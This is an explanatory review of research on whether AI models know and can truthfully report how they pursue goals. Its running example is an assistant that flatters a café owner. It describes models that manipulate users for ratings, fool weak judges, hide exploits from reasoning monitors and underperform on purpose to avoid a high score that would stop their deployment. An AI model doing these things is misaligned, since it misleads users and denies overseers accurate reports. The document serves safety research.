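Removing feedback doesn't remove all manipulation either. Carroll and colleagues note that language models seem to pick up manipulative behaviour from internet text. A pure predictor asked to continue a friend's letter about the café might well write warm praise, because friends do. But it would flatter about as often as the people who wrote its data, and training would not push it to flatter more.

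Keeping a system unaware makes it less useful. Another commenter expected that once someone had built a powerful model of the world, someone else would soon turn it into an agent, a system that chooses actions by their predicted consequences, because agents are so useful. Byrnes answered that an oracle need only be good enough to help people design a safe agent before others build an unsafe one. Developers have since turned language models into agents in much the way the commenter expected.

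### Predictions that make themselves true

Even a system that only predicts can change what happens. *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* defines a self-fulfilling prophecy as a prediction that makes itself true. It argues that such predictions tend to hide the mistakes behind them, because people have no reason to look for an error when a prediction comes true. Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019), which prompted John_Maxwell's post, raises this worry about a prediction machine.

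A commenter on John_Maxwell's post described a simple model of how this could happen, which also works for cafés. A bank uses a predictor to forecast which cafés will survive. If it predicts survival, the café survives 99% of the time. If it predicts closure, the bank withdraws its credit and the café always closes. The predictor doesn't know that its forecasts matter. It assumes that every café has the same fixed chance *p* of surviving, so it predicts survival for a randomly chosen share *p* of them. The share that actually survives is

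0.99 × *p*

which is always slightly less than the predictor expected. It lowers its estimate, more cafés close, and it lowers the estimate again. The process settles only when *p* reaches zero. By then the predictor forecasts that every café will close, and it is always right.

With these numbers, *p* would fall slowly, taking almost six years to halve if the bank retrained the predictor every month on the previous month's cafés alone. But the predictor never represents its own influence, and its accuracy record eventually becomes perfect. Neither the system nor its usual metric would reveal the harm, which would occur even if nobody's judgement were biased.

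The cause is again feedback. This predictor trains on events that followed its own forecasts, whereas one trained once on old records can't affect the outcomes it learns from. *Predictors as Agents* makes a similar point about a system that predicts what a camera in an AI laboratory will see. People in the laboratory may act on its predictions, so training it for accuracy can make it behave like an agent.

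Scoring predictions on accuracy can also reward a false one. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes a hospital that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without the extra care and 20% with it. Forecasting either number would be wrong by 70 percentage points, because a forecast of 90% triggers the care and a forecast of 20% does not. The most accurate forecast is exactly 70%, which is off by only 20 points. Since 70% is not above the threshold, these patients don't get the extra care, and 90% of them die.

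Ordinary training would not settle on 70%, because the forecast would keep moving back and forth across the threshold. Hudson lists other ways a predictor could come to influence outcomes. It might search for the forecast with the best expected score, or apply a habit learned from old data in a setting where its forecasts affect outcomes. Selection can also lead to such influence, for instance when population-based training or economic competition favours predictors with better scores.

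Byrnes's main defence is to ask the oracle only about worlds without oracles, such as one in which a group with no access to AI finds a treatment for Alzheimer's disease. This avoids many loops, but it makes the oracle less useful for questions about a world that does contain AI. Asking it to predict what would happen if everyone ignored its answer keeps the question closer to reality, but the imagined world still contains other predictors. Suppose two companies' oracles forecast chip prices, and each predicts what would happen if nobody saw its own forecast. Rubi and Johannes point out that each will still take the other's forecast into account. The two may adjust to each other until they reach a self-fulfilling forecast.

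A predictor can make self-fulfilling prophecies without being self-aware. In *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness*, John_Maxwell imagines a predictor that writes a story about the future and revises it until it is plausible. If the predictor treats some other machine as always right, it will rate any story in which that machine makes a mistake as implausible. It will keep revising until the other machine's forecast matches the events that follow, which favours forecasts that cause what they predict. Byrnes accepted the argument and suggested excluding all such machines from the question.

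Hudson's own remedy is to make two predictors compete. Both forecast the result of each possible decision, and each earns points only by being more accurate than the other. A predictor then gains nothing by steering people towards an easily predictable outcome, because this makes the other predictor's task easier too. Hudson proves that honest forecasts are an equilibrium under this scheme if both predictors know the true probabilities, and found in a toy experiment that this kind of training could remove manipulative behaviour a model had already learned.

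### Training a system to ignore its influence

Other researchers accept that a system will learn from people's reactions, but try to ensure that it gains nothing by changing them. Carroll and colleagues describe one way to hide the incentive to change people, by training the system with a deliberately false causal model in which its outputs don't affect certain parts of a person's state.

Farquhar and colleagues developed this idea into what they call path-specific objectives. They call a part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what state it should be in and easy to do harm by changing it on purpose. Someone's political beliefs might be an example. Let *U* be the reward, *Z* the delicate part and *a* the action the system is considering. Ordinary training maximises the expected value of *U* after *a*. A path-specific objective instead maximises

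E(*U* after *a*, with *Z* as it would have been under a default action)

so any reward that *a* would gain by changing *Z* disappears from the calculation.

In the simplest example, an agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point. The short way would earn 10, but a person is standing on the path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and collects the 10 points. With the path-specific objective, training scores every action as if the person were still on the path, so the agent gains nothing by pushing and goes the long way. If the person ends up in the river by accident, the agent takes the short way, because it still observes where the person is. It just has no incentive to move them.

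On the simulated news site, the method slowed the drift in users' interests and added less than 15% to the training time. The recommender could still build loyalty by serving users well. But the method needs a default for users' interests, and over several steps, experiments alone can't establish what those interests would have been, so designers need a simulation or further assumptions.

The method stops a system from using people's beliefs as a tool, but it doesn't prevent every harmful effect on them. Farquhar and colleagues say it is safe only if the delicate part is also "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to damage it. The recommender will still show a user the posts that best suit her present views, even if they radicalise her. Like a short horizon, the method leaves a system free to exploit weaknesses that people already have.

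If a company corrects each recommender's training but then keeps the version with the best raw engagement figures, selection can bring the incentive back, as it did with short-sighted recommenders. Krueger and colleagues tried to prevent this by moving each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that if a learner made a user more predictable, a competitor would get the benefit. This brought failures down to nearly normal levels in their simple tests, though with small populations and very frequent selection, learners still cooperated with their future selves up to 20% of the time. It did not work well on the simulated news site. When Farquhar's team repeated the experiment, swapping environments slowed learning at first but eventually made the recommenders more accurate, which led to more drift.

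Myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval (MONA), which Farquhar and colleagues proposed in 2025, shortens the time horizon of training rewards. Training rewards each step only for its immediate result and for an overseer's judgement of whether it is a sensible step towards the longer goal. Later results don't affect the reward for earlier steps. An assistant trained this way would get no reward for making a user dependent over twenty conversations, unless each step looked good to the overseer. It could still be rewarded for flattering the overseer in a single answer. Choosing among several such assistants by their long-term revenue would also let later results influence which behaviour is selected.

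### Whether the two sides mean the same knowledge

Byrnes wants a system without a concept of itself, while the case for reports requires one that represents how it reaches its goals. These demands are partly compatible, because a system could know that praise pleases a user while knowing nothing about itself. But they conflict over the effect a particular output will have on a particular person, since a report of the system's means has to include that effect and a consequence-blind oracle has to ignore it when choosing what to output.

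A commenter on Byrnes's post thought that the important question was how a system uses knowledge of its own influence. In the commenter's view, a system that chooses its text based on the consequences it predicts is an agent, whatever it knows about the computer it runs on. A system that only describes what it expects would not become an agent if a statement about that computer were added to its memory. If this is right, a system could safely know about its influence as long as that knowledge played no part in choosing its outputs.

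Path-specific objectives are one way to arrange this. The agent in the ice-cream example could know that pushing works, and could presumably tell a supervisor so, but would gain nothing by pushing. However, the knowledge would remain in the system, and anyone could use it by restoring the ordinary objective.

Another way is to keep the knowledge in a separate system. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" designed to explain the world rather than act in it. One part generates theories to account for the data, another uses them to answer questions, and both keep track of their uncertainty. The paper suggests using it as a guardrail for AI agents. Such a system could read the assistant's draft to the café owner and estimate how likely the praise was to make her sign the lease, but it would not choose any of the assistant's words.

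This arrangement would give supervisors much of what they want from a report of means, including the expected effect on the user. It would not show how the assistant arrived at its draft, so supervisors could not distinguish the reflex from a planner that wrote the same words. The arrangement could also fail if the company trained the assistant on the Scientist AI's estimates. Training would then reward flattery whose effects the Scientist AI underestimated, and the assistant could learn to exploit those errors without representing them.

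## Whether present models know their own strategies

A supervisor who wants to know how the assistant came to praise the café owner's plan may have to ask the assistant. The argument's fourth premise implies that a system that represents how it pursues its goals could tell her, but only if that information reaches the part of the system that explains its answers. Researchers have tested whether language models can report how they reach their answers in several simple cases, with mixed results.

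### Explanations that only sound right

If asked why it praised the plan, the assistant might reply that the owner's commitment was impressive. It could write this without self-knowledge, because people often explain their praise this way.

People's explanations of their own behaviour aren't very reliable either. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) cites a 1977 paper by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson for the finding that people often make up these explanations without intending to deceive. Later work suggests that people who seem to be inspecting their memory may be relying on a cruder cue, such as how familiar the material feels.

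Language models have read many human explanations, so they can imitate these explanations even in situations where they can't be true. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process. It listed six steps, from brainstorming to revision, and claimed to have read the poem aloud several times, which it had no way of doing. Comșa and Shanahan think the rest was most likely imitation too, although they allow that a few of the steps might loosely correspond to something in the network.

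A model's false explanation of how it did a task is harder to spot when people do the task differently. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, notes that models can fail to accurately describe the mechanisms they use for calculations. For example, a model might add 47 and 38 by combining a rough estimate of the total with a separate calculation of the last digit, then tell the user that it added the units and carried the one. The answer and the method described would both be correct, even though the model had used a different method.

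A model's report about itself can be true but uninformative. Lindsey's example is a model that correctly calls itself a transformer-based language model because its developers trained it to say so. Similarly, an assistant that flatters people might admit it because it has read news stories about flattering chatbots, and it would still say so if the company fixed the problem. Lindsey therefore requires reports to be grounded as well as accurate, meaning that a different internal state would have led to a different report.

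### Comparing a model with an outsider

Researchers can test whether the assistant is just guessing well by having a second model study its past answers and make the same predictions. Suppose the assistant predicts whether it will praise the plans of 100 new users and is right about 80 of them. If the second model is also right about 80, the supervisors could have learned as much from the assistant's past answers. If the second model is right about only 65, the assistant may have access to something the second model lacks.

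In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and trained other models on the same facts about that behaviour. The models predicted their own behaviour better than the other models did. However, they struggled when the behaviour involved a long output, such as a story, and the training did not carry over to related tasks such as coordinating with copies of themselves.

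A model can predict its own behavior without knowing the reasons for it. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) point out in *Self-Interpretability* that a model could work out the response it would give and then identify the feature that the question asks about. The assistant could correctly predict that it will praise a plan by drafting the praise internally, but a supervisor would not learn from this prediction why it praises the plan.

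The comparison also depends on the choice of second model, because one that learned from different data might predict the assistant badly just because the two are unlike each other. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, addressed this by including models that differ only in the random numbers their training started from.

"Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language" tested 21 open models on pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. The first experiment measured each model's preference directly, by how much more probability it assigned to one sentence than the other, and then asked the model which sentence was better English or whether each was acceptable. If a model can introspect, its stated judgements should match its own probabilities better than they match those of a nearly identical model.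 The experiment found no such advantage. A model's judgements matched another model's probabilities somewhat better when the two models were more similar, but even within a single model the correlation between judgements and probabilities never exceeded 0.25. A second experiment on predicting words gave the same result.

Unlike the models in Binder's study, these models were not trained to predict themselves, and knowledge of grammar may be unusually hard to put into words. Still, the result means that a model's success at predicting itself is weak evidence of introspection unless it is compared with an outsider that closely resembles it.

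A related experiment tested whether models can judge their own temperature, a setting that controls how random their output is. Comșa and Shanahan had described a Gemini model inferring its temperature from what it had written, and they counted this as a minimal case of introspection. In reply, Song and colleagues asked four models to write factual, neutral or "crazy" sentences about elephants, unicorns and murlocs (creatures from a video game), and then to judge their temperature. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the actual setting. They were no better at judging their own temperature than another model's.

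An outside predictor can be much simpler than a language model. In an earlier experiment, models had learned to predict labels that researchers computed from the models' internal activity while they read short statements about right and wrong. Singh and colleagues gave a simple classifier only the raw input, before the network had processed it, and it predicted one version of these labels at least as well as the models did. For another version, they shuffled the moral labels before computing the new ones, so that the new labels had nothing to do with morality. The models' accuracy fell almost to what they would have achieved by always giving the most common answer. Apparently, they had been classifying the statements rather than detecting their own internal activity.

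*Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion. Using a benchmark designed to separate self-knowledge from outside inference, it finds that frontier models have privileged access to their own policies, even without explicit training for it, but that this ability doesn't readily transfer between models or tasks. That may explain part of the disagreement, since a model could have privileged access to one kind of fact about itself but not to others, such as its knowledge of grammar or its temperature.

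### Reporting what training taught

Stronger evidence comes from experiments in which researchers give a model a new tendency and then ask the model about it. The researchers know the right answer because they chose the tendency. Betley and others, whose study Plunkett and colleagues built on, trained models on examples of behaviour, such as risky or cautious choices, without ever describing the tendency. The models could then report it with significant accuracy, and one trained to write insecure code could report that its code was insecure.

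Song, Mahowald and Hu suggest a simpler explanation for some of this. The models may already have learned from ordinary text that unsafe code and descriptions of unsafe code appear together. If so, training them to produce one could make them produce the other without any self-examination.

Plunkett and colleagues made this explanation much less likely by using arbitrary preferences. They invented 100 characters, each of whom chose between two options of one kind, such as two condos for Macbeth. Each character had five random weights between −100 and +100, for features such as floor space or ceiling height, and always picked the option with the higher weighted total. Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones, so a model could not use common sense to guess which he preferred. The team trained OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character without showing them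 the weights.

They then asked each model to imagine making a choice for the character and to report how heavily it was weighing each feature. Choices and reports took place in separate conversations, so the model couldn't infer the weights from its earlier choices. The correlation between the reported weights and those actually used was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. When they asked the original models the same questions, without the training, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01.

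This is good evidence that the models had learned something about their own decisions. But a correlation of 0.54 means the reports account for less than a third of the variation in the weights, so a supervisor who relied on them would often be wrong about a particular feature. Plunkett and colleagues don't claim to know whether the models introspected. Training might have stored a fact such as "Macbeth dislikes high ceilings", which the model could look up both when choosing and when reporting. A stored fact like that might be enough for a supervisor who wanted to know about a standing habit, but it would be less useful for finding out what happened in one unusual conversation.

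In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) repeated the experiment with open models and followed them through training. In one 32-billion-parameter model, its choices matched the trained preferences long before its reports did.

| Model | Correlation of choices with trained preferences | Correlation of reports with choices |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.84 | 0.54 |
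| GPT-4o-mini | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3 32B, earlier in training | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3 32B, later in training | 0.92 | 0.83 |

The Qwen model's reports of its preferences became much more accurate as it continued to practise choosing, even though nobody trained it to report them. The earlier version acted on preferences it could barely describe, much like the silent planner. A company that judged its assistant by behaviour alone couldn't tell the earlier version from the later one.

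A language model processes its input in a series of layers, and Atkinson and colleagues found that the later version relied on preference information in earlier layers than its predecessor did. They suspect that a model can put information into words only if it appears early enough. To test whether choosing and reporting shared a source, they trained 32 pairs of models, each pair on a single new character. Both models in each pair chose well, but only one reported its preferences accurately. They measured which parts of the added weights mattered for each task. On a scale where 1 means the same pattern, the similarity between the two tasks averaged 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the others.

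A measure like this could in principle show whether a report is grounded without anyone judging its content, but so far it has worked only on a narrow task with known preferences. The delay between acting and reporting also doesn't occur in every model. A Gemma model with 31 billion parameters learned to report accurately without this delay, while Qwen models with 4 and 8 billion parameters chose well but ended up giving reports that tended to contradict their choices.

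### Planting a concept in the network

Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, tested whether models could notice a direct change to their internal activity. He recorded a model's activity while it read text about a concept, subtracted its activity on a comparison text, and added the difference to the model's activity while it was doing something else. He told the model that researchers might inject "thoughts" and asked whether it noticed any. In one trial the injected concept was text in capital letters, and Claude Opus 4.1 reported a thought about loudness or shouting.

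The model mentioned the injection immediately, before it had written anything that could have revealed the concept to it. When the injection used the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. These were the most capable models Lindsey tested and generally did best, so newer ones may do better. He stresses that the models usually failed and often added details nobody could verify, such as that a thought felt "overly intense".

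Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to the café owner's case because it concerns whether a model meant what it wrote. He inserted the word "bread" as the model's reply where it made no sense. When asked about it afterwards, the model said the word was an accident. But when he also planted the concept of bread in the model's activity before the reply, the model said it had meant the word. It seems to have used its earlier activity to decide whether the reply was its own. The result also shows that the model can be wrong about its intentions, since the intention to write "bread" came from Lindsey.

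### Noticing that something is odd

Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the model both noticed a planted concept and named it. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) asked whether the two abilities have the same source. They repeated the experiment on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, with 821 concepts.

In Lederman and Mahowald's experiments, Qwen detected 53.9% of planted concepts at its best layer and Llama 31.7%, counting only coherent responses. Neither reported anything in the trials without a planted concept. They were much worse at naming what they had detected, with best rates of 13.9% for Qwen and 12.9% for Llama. When Qwen named a specific wrong concept, it guessed "apple" 74.8% of the time, and "apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess. Wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant things,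 and they did not resemble the planted concept.

Models may have named planted concepts correctly without introspection, because a model with "bread" planted in its activity is more likely to write "bread" about anything. When Lederman and Mahowald ended the planting just before the model began its reply, the model still detected the disturbance about as often, but it mentioned the right word much less often when the concept had been planted in the middle and later layers. It also wrote wrong guesses after about 12 words, sooner than correct ones, as if it defaulted to "apple" unless the planted concept had time to override that guess.

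The planted concepts also made Qwen more willing to agree with odd claims. At one of the settings where it detected them best, it said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and agreed 16.3% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Both rates were lower than its detection rate at that setting, so Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models do introspect. They think the models can tell that something unusual has happened and then make up what it was, and they compare this with Nisbett and Wilson's account of people.

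Singh and colleagues doubt that the models can even tell when their internal activity has been changed. In the original design, a model can succeed by noticing anything unusual. They added trials that left the network's activity unchanged but used a prompt telling the model that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B often reported a planted thought in these trials. When the possible answers also included tampering through the prompt, the models still could not tell the two kinds of tampering apart. Llama mostly chose the planted thought, and Qwen strongly favored reporting no interference.

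They could not test the Claude models that Lindsey used, and they accept that training could probably teach a model the distinction. They also use a stricter standard for introspection, which requires a model to represent something about its own representations. A program that printed "my activations were altered" whenever some internal number passed a threshold might always be right without monitoring itself in any richer sense.

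A reliable alarm is useful to a supervisor however it works, but the richer standard matters when she wants to know whether the ability will extend to untested questions. The experiments with planted concepts give little reason to expect that it will. A planted concept disturbs the network's normal activity, but flattery learned in training is part of that activity, so an assistant that could detect every disturbance might still find nothing odd about praising the café owner.

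### Information a model holds but doesn't report

A model may fail to report how it reaches a goal because it doesn't represent its strategy, or because it does but that information doesn't reach its answer. Asking better questions might help only in the second case.

Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, measured the two separately. They gave a model nine numbered sentences, disturbed its activity during one of them, and asked which one. They also trained a simple classifier to identify the sentence from the model's activity just before it answered. Early in the training of a 32-billion-parameter model, the classifier was right 98.3% of the time and the model 11.1%, the score expected from guessing. By the end of training, the classifier had reached 99.1% and the model 89.6%.

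The information was therefore present long before the model could report it, though the model may not have later used the same signal as the classifier. The accuracy of 89.6% is also less impressive than it looks, because the disturbance was four times the size of the network's typical activity. It left such an obvious trace that a classifier found the right sentence 37.2% of the time even before the model had any training. When the disturbance entered the network at a later layer, the finished model's accuracy fell to 37.7%. Rubin and colleagues conclude that success at this task doesn't necessarily imply broad access to what the network is computing. The ways an assistant's praise earns its rating probably don't leave such an obvious trace.

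Training can also teach a model to withhold information. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced how the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 detects planted concepts. The model answers "no" by default. Some features in the network respond to a disturbance and suppress others that produce this answer. A mostly separate mechanism in later layers identifies the concept, which fits Lederman and Mahowald's findings.

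Macar and colleagues suspected that training models to refuse requests had also taught them to deny having thoughts. When they removed the pattern of activity associated with refusal, the detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. An assistant's denial that it has any strategy is therefore weak evidence that it has none to disclose, since the assistant may be repeating a denial it learned in training.

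They also found that models trained only to predict text could not tell trials with a planted concept from ordinary ones. At that stage, Gemma reported a planted concept about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. Another model, which was available at every stage of training, gained the ability after training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. This training resembles RLHF, so the kind of process that can teach a model to flatter can also make it better at detecting a disturbance in its own activity. The result does not suggest that the model could also detect the flattery.

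*A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (Geiping, 2026) explains why models might know so little about themselves. In training, a model never observes its own internal states. For example, some models are divided into many small networks called experts. Such a model could in principle report which expert in layer 17 responded most to a given word. An engineer can look up the answer, but ordinary training never shows it to the model. Geiping argues that models can't report such facts accurately unless someone teaches them to.

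The same applies to an assistant trained on ratings, because its training includes no information about which of its answers became more likely. If it learns to report how it reaches its goals, it does so as a by-product of training, just as the Qwen model learned to report its preferences.

### Does a flattering model know why it flatters?

None of these experiments tested whether a model trained on people's approval knows that it exploits a bias. Plunkett's models reported preferences that researchers had chosen, and Lindsey's models reported concepts that he had planted. Williams and colleagues trained a model on ratings, and it described a manipulative plan in its scratchpad, but only under pressure. Their study also had no outside observer to compare the model with.

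The café owner's assistant could know three increasingly useful things. It could know that it tends to praise people, the sort of tendency Betley's models reported. It could know how much weight it gives to praise compared with accuracy, as Plunkett's models knew how much weight they gave to ceilings and floor space. Or it could know that praise raises ratings by pleasing people rather than informing them, which is what a report of means requires. The experiments provide evidence that models can have the first two kinds of knowledge, though in much simpler settings. The third concerns a causal path through another person's mind, which a model could fail to represent even with perfect access to its own weights.

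Researchers could combine existing methods to test whether a model knows its own strategy. In one of Williams's experiments, a favourite colour marked the users who would reward harmful answers. A researcher could train one copy of a model with red as the marker and another with blue, then ask each in a new conversation which users it treats differently. If both name red, they are guessing. If each names the colour it was trained with, they know something about their behaviour, and the researcher can check whether an outsider who has read the same transcripts answers as accurately.

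Testing knowledge of means would be harder. Suppose one group of simulated users rewards warm answers because its members enjoy warmth, and another because the warm answers happen to contain better information. Two models, each trained on one group, might both become warm. If they then give the same explanation for their warmth, at least one is wrong. The training conversations would have to contain some evidence of the difference, such as in the users' replies, because a model can't learn a distinction that never appears in its training.

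Until someone runs such a test, the fourth premise has only partial support. Models can sometimes report preferences they acquired in training, but their reports can lag well behind their behaviour. An assistant that flatters by reflex could still help the supervisor by saying that it doesn't know why it praised the plan, since she would then look for the cause in its training. But a model that claims to have read its poem aloud, or that guesses "apple" when it can't tell what a researcher has planted, may well make up a reason instead.

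## Whether models can be trained to report their means truthfully

If the café owner's assistant makes up reasons for its praise, its developers can try to train it to give the real ones. According to the fifth premise, this can work well enough for supervisors to rely on the reports. But training needs something to check each report against, and nobody has a record of why an assistant flattered a particular user. Researchers have used several substitutes for such a record, and what a model learns depends a good deal on which one they use.

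### A second answer rewarded for honesty

Researchers at OpenAI have trained models to add a "confession" to their main answer. In it, the model lists the objectives its answer should have met, states whether it met each one, and notes any doubts or judgement calls. A judge model scores the confession only for honesty, and confessing to cheating doesn't reduce the reward for the main answer. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares this arrangement to an anonymous tip line.

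The judge has no answer key, so a model might learn to fool it. Barak and colleagues argue that honesty is usually the easier way to earn the reward. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a hard programming task and a 50% chance of tricking the tests, so cheating earns more reward on average. A confession that falsely denies the cheating might also fool the judge half the time. But the model can show the judge exactly how it cheated, and if that convinces the judge more than half the time, admitting the cheating earns more reward on average than denying it.

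In one experiment, a weak judge graded both a model's answers and its confessions about them. One task was to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The judge was bad at counting, and the model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of other lengths. As training went on, the judge caught fewer of these failures in the answers, yet the accuracy of the confessions rose to nearly 100%. A judge that overlooks a sentence of the wrong length can still check it when a confession points it out.

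A confession could probably reveal that the assistant had left out the café's rent, but it is less likely to reveal why the answer earned a high rating. In one test, models had a reason to give wrong answers on purpose, because a high score would have stopped their deployment. Confession training seemed to make the results worse. The team read the transcripts and found that most apparent failures were borderline cases in which the model admitted its wrong answers but didn't say that it had been trying to avoid a high score.

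The team also tested how well automated monitors could detect properties of a model's behaviour, such as the influence of a hint or a bias, when given the model's confession, its written reasoning or both. In many cases, monitors did worse with confessions than with the reasoning. Barak and colleagues consider these tests a poor match for confessions, which are meant to reveal wrongdoing. But a report of means has to describe influences such as hints and biases, whether or not they involve wrongdoing.

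Models were also less likely to confess when they had broken a rule out of confusion than when they had done so intentionally. Barak and colleagues add that a model may confess honestly to what people ask about but not to problems they didn't know to ask about. Confessions are therefore better suited to the version of the assistant that conceals its strategy than to the one that flatters by reflex.

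### Admitting a hidden objective

In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained a model to admit small mistakes and tested whether it would then admit larger secrets. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges about school-level facts. In half of these, the model gave a false answer. The user then asked whether the answer was true, and the model always replied honestly.

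The test tasks were very different. They lasted 20 to 150 turns, and the prompt gave the model a secret objective and told it not to reveal it. For example, the model had to tutor someone while getting them to provide their email address, or book flights only with one far more expensive airline. When asked directly, the original model always denied having a secret objective. The fine-tuned model almost always admitted it, and when it had no secret objective, it falsely claimed one in at most 1% of cases. Further questions brought out 28 to 100% of the details, depending on the task. Even when the researchers supplied an innocent cover story, the model revealed as much as before in three of the four tasks. It remained just as good at pursuing the secret objectives.

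The researchers could easily score these reports because they had written the objective into the prompt. The experiment therefore tested whether the model would disclose an objective it had already been given.

Another experiment by Li and colleagues shows that the training teaches a model to state what it takes to be true, whether or not it is, and that this habit carries over to questions about hidden objectives. They chose hard exam questions that the model consistently got wrong, usually with the same wrong answer. They trained one version to say whether its answers were true according to the answer key, which meant disowning answers it apparently believed. This version mostly failed to admit hidden objectives. They trained another version to call its answers true or false according to what it apparently believed, and this restored much of the training's effect on admitting hidden objectives.

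This training helps much more when a model conceals its means than when it doesn't know them. A reflex assistant trained this way could tell the café owner's supervisor that it praised the plan because the plan was good, without hiding anything. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method requires a model that can state its objective, and that a model trained on examples of behaviour might not be able to.

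Some models have the relevant information but can't express it, and other kinds of training may help them. Atkinson and colleagues found that training only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers of a 40-layer Qwen model made it report its trained preferences much more faithfully than training later layers too. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports that adding a single trained vector to a model's activity can also improve its detection of planted concepts by 75 percentage points.

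Geiping trained models to report facts about their own processing, such as which expert in a layer responded most to a given word. With 256 experts to choose from, a model would rarely guess correctly. The models learned to answer a range of such questions without losing other abilities. The correct answers could be read from inside the network, but nobody can find the full reason praise raised a rating there, because part of the explanation lies in the user's mind.

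### Written reasoning as a report

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a supervisor can read this as a report of how they reached the answer. Experiments can check whether this report is accurate. In *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025) gave a model multiple-choice questions with cues that pointed to a wrong answer, such as a note that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. If the model picks A, but picks C when the note names C, the note is determining its answer, and faithful reasoning should mention this. The test doesn't require inspecting the network or relying on anyone's impression of the explanation.

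Models' written reasoning often leaves out what led to their answers. Turpin and colleagues cite *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen and others, 2025) as showing that models can learn to systematically exploit cues that suggest an answer while seldom mentioning them. Turpin and colleagues got a similar result with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model. After reinforcement learning that rewarded the wrong answers suggested by the cues, the model followed the cues more than 99% of the time but mentioned them in only about 11% of those cases.

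They then tried a remedy that they applied before the reinforcement learning. They collected cases in which a cue had changed the model's answer without being mentioned, had another model edit the reasoning to acknowledge the cue, and fine-tuned on the edited versions. This stage used two kinds of cue, and the main results are for five others. To measure what a supervisor would miss, they calculated

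(share of answers that follow the cue) × (1 − share of those that mention it)

After reinforcement learning, this was 6% for the model with the remedy and 88% for the model without it. A third model, first trained to ignore cues, did worst, at 99%. Reinforcement learning taught it to follow the cues again, but the model hardly ever mentioned them.

Unlike confessions, this remedy addresses ignorance. Researchers establish by experiment what influenced the answer, so they can write a true explanation even if the model never represented that influence. But the fine-tuned model may have learned mainly to say it was influenced whenever it saw a cue. By the end of reinforcement learning, it mentioned cues almost every time, and this was nearly always correct because it almost always followed them.

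The team checked for this by averaging the model's accuracy on answers that a cue had influenced and its accuracy on answers that the cue had not. Guessing would give 50%. The average rose from 68% to a peak of 77%, then fell to 57% late in training. The explanations also became less informative. The model would write that it had noticed a hint without indicating what it would otherwise have answered, which is about as helpful as an assistant warning in every reply that its answer may be flattering.

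There may be no general answer to how faithful even a single model's reasoning is, partly because faithfulness varies with where and how the model receives cues about preferences (*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues Are Delivered*, 2026).

The difficulty of the task also affects whether a model's written reasoning reveals an exploit. Turpin and colleagues' cues were so simple that the model could exploit them without written reasoning. If a task can't be done without it, a model that doesn't mention an exploit probably isn't using one. Flattering someone in a single reply takes little reasoning, so a supervisor reading the assistant's reasoning is more likely to find a sustained effort to make a user dependent than habitual flattery.

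Developers can also make written reasoning less revealing by training against it. Turpin and colleagues cite an experiment by Baker and others in which a model learned to hide its exploits, instead of giving them up, under strong pressure from a monitor that read its reasoning. This is a good reason to keep the reasoning away from the graders that set the rewards. *Split Personality Training* (2026) takes a similar precaution to keep the training of an honest reporter from changing the model's main answer. It puts the reporter in a separate set of added weights, which are switched off while the model writes that answer. Confession training, by contrast, changes the weights that the model uses for its ordinary work.

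### Reading the model's internal states

Other tools are designed to bypass a model's habits of explanation. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained copies of a model to take the original's internal activity as input and answer questions about it in ordinary language. The training used about a million examples with known answers, such as what instructions the original had received or which words came next. The researchers then tested these oracles on models that had learned secrets, including some that hinted at a word but never said it.

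Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, studied what fine-tuning had changed in a model's weights. They built nearly 600 copies of Llama 3.3 70B, each with a known behaviour, such as playing down fire risks or always choosing the cheapest home. They then trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights, to make any copy describe its own behaviour. The model still produces the description itself, but the adapter makes it less able to withhold what it has learned.

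| Tool | What it had to find | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Activation oracle | A secret word | 21% |
| Activation oracle | A hidden instruction that the model was following | 59% |
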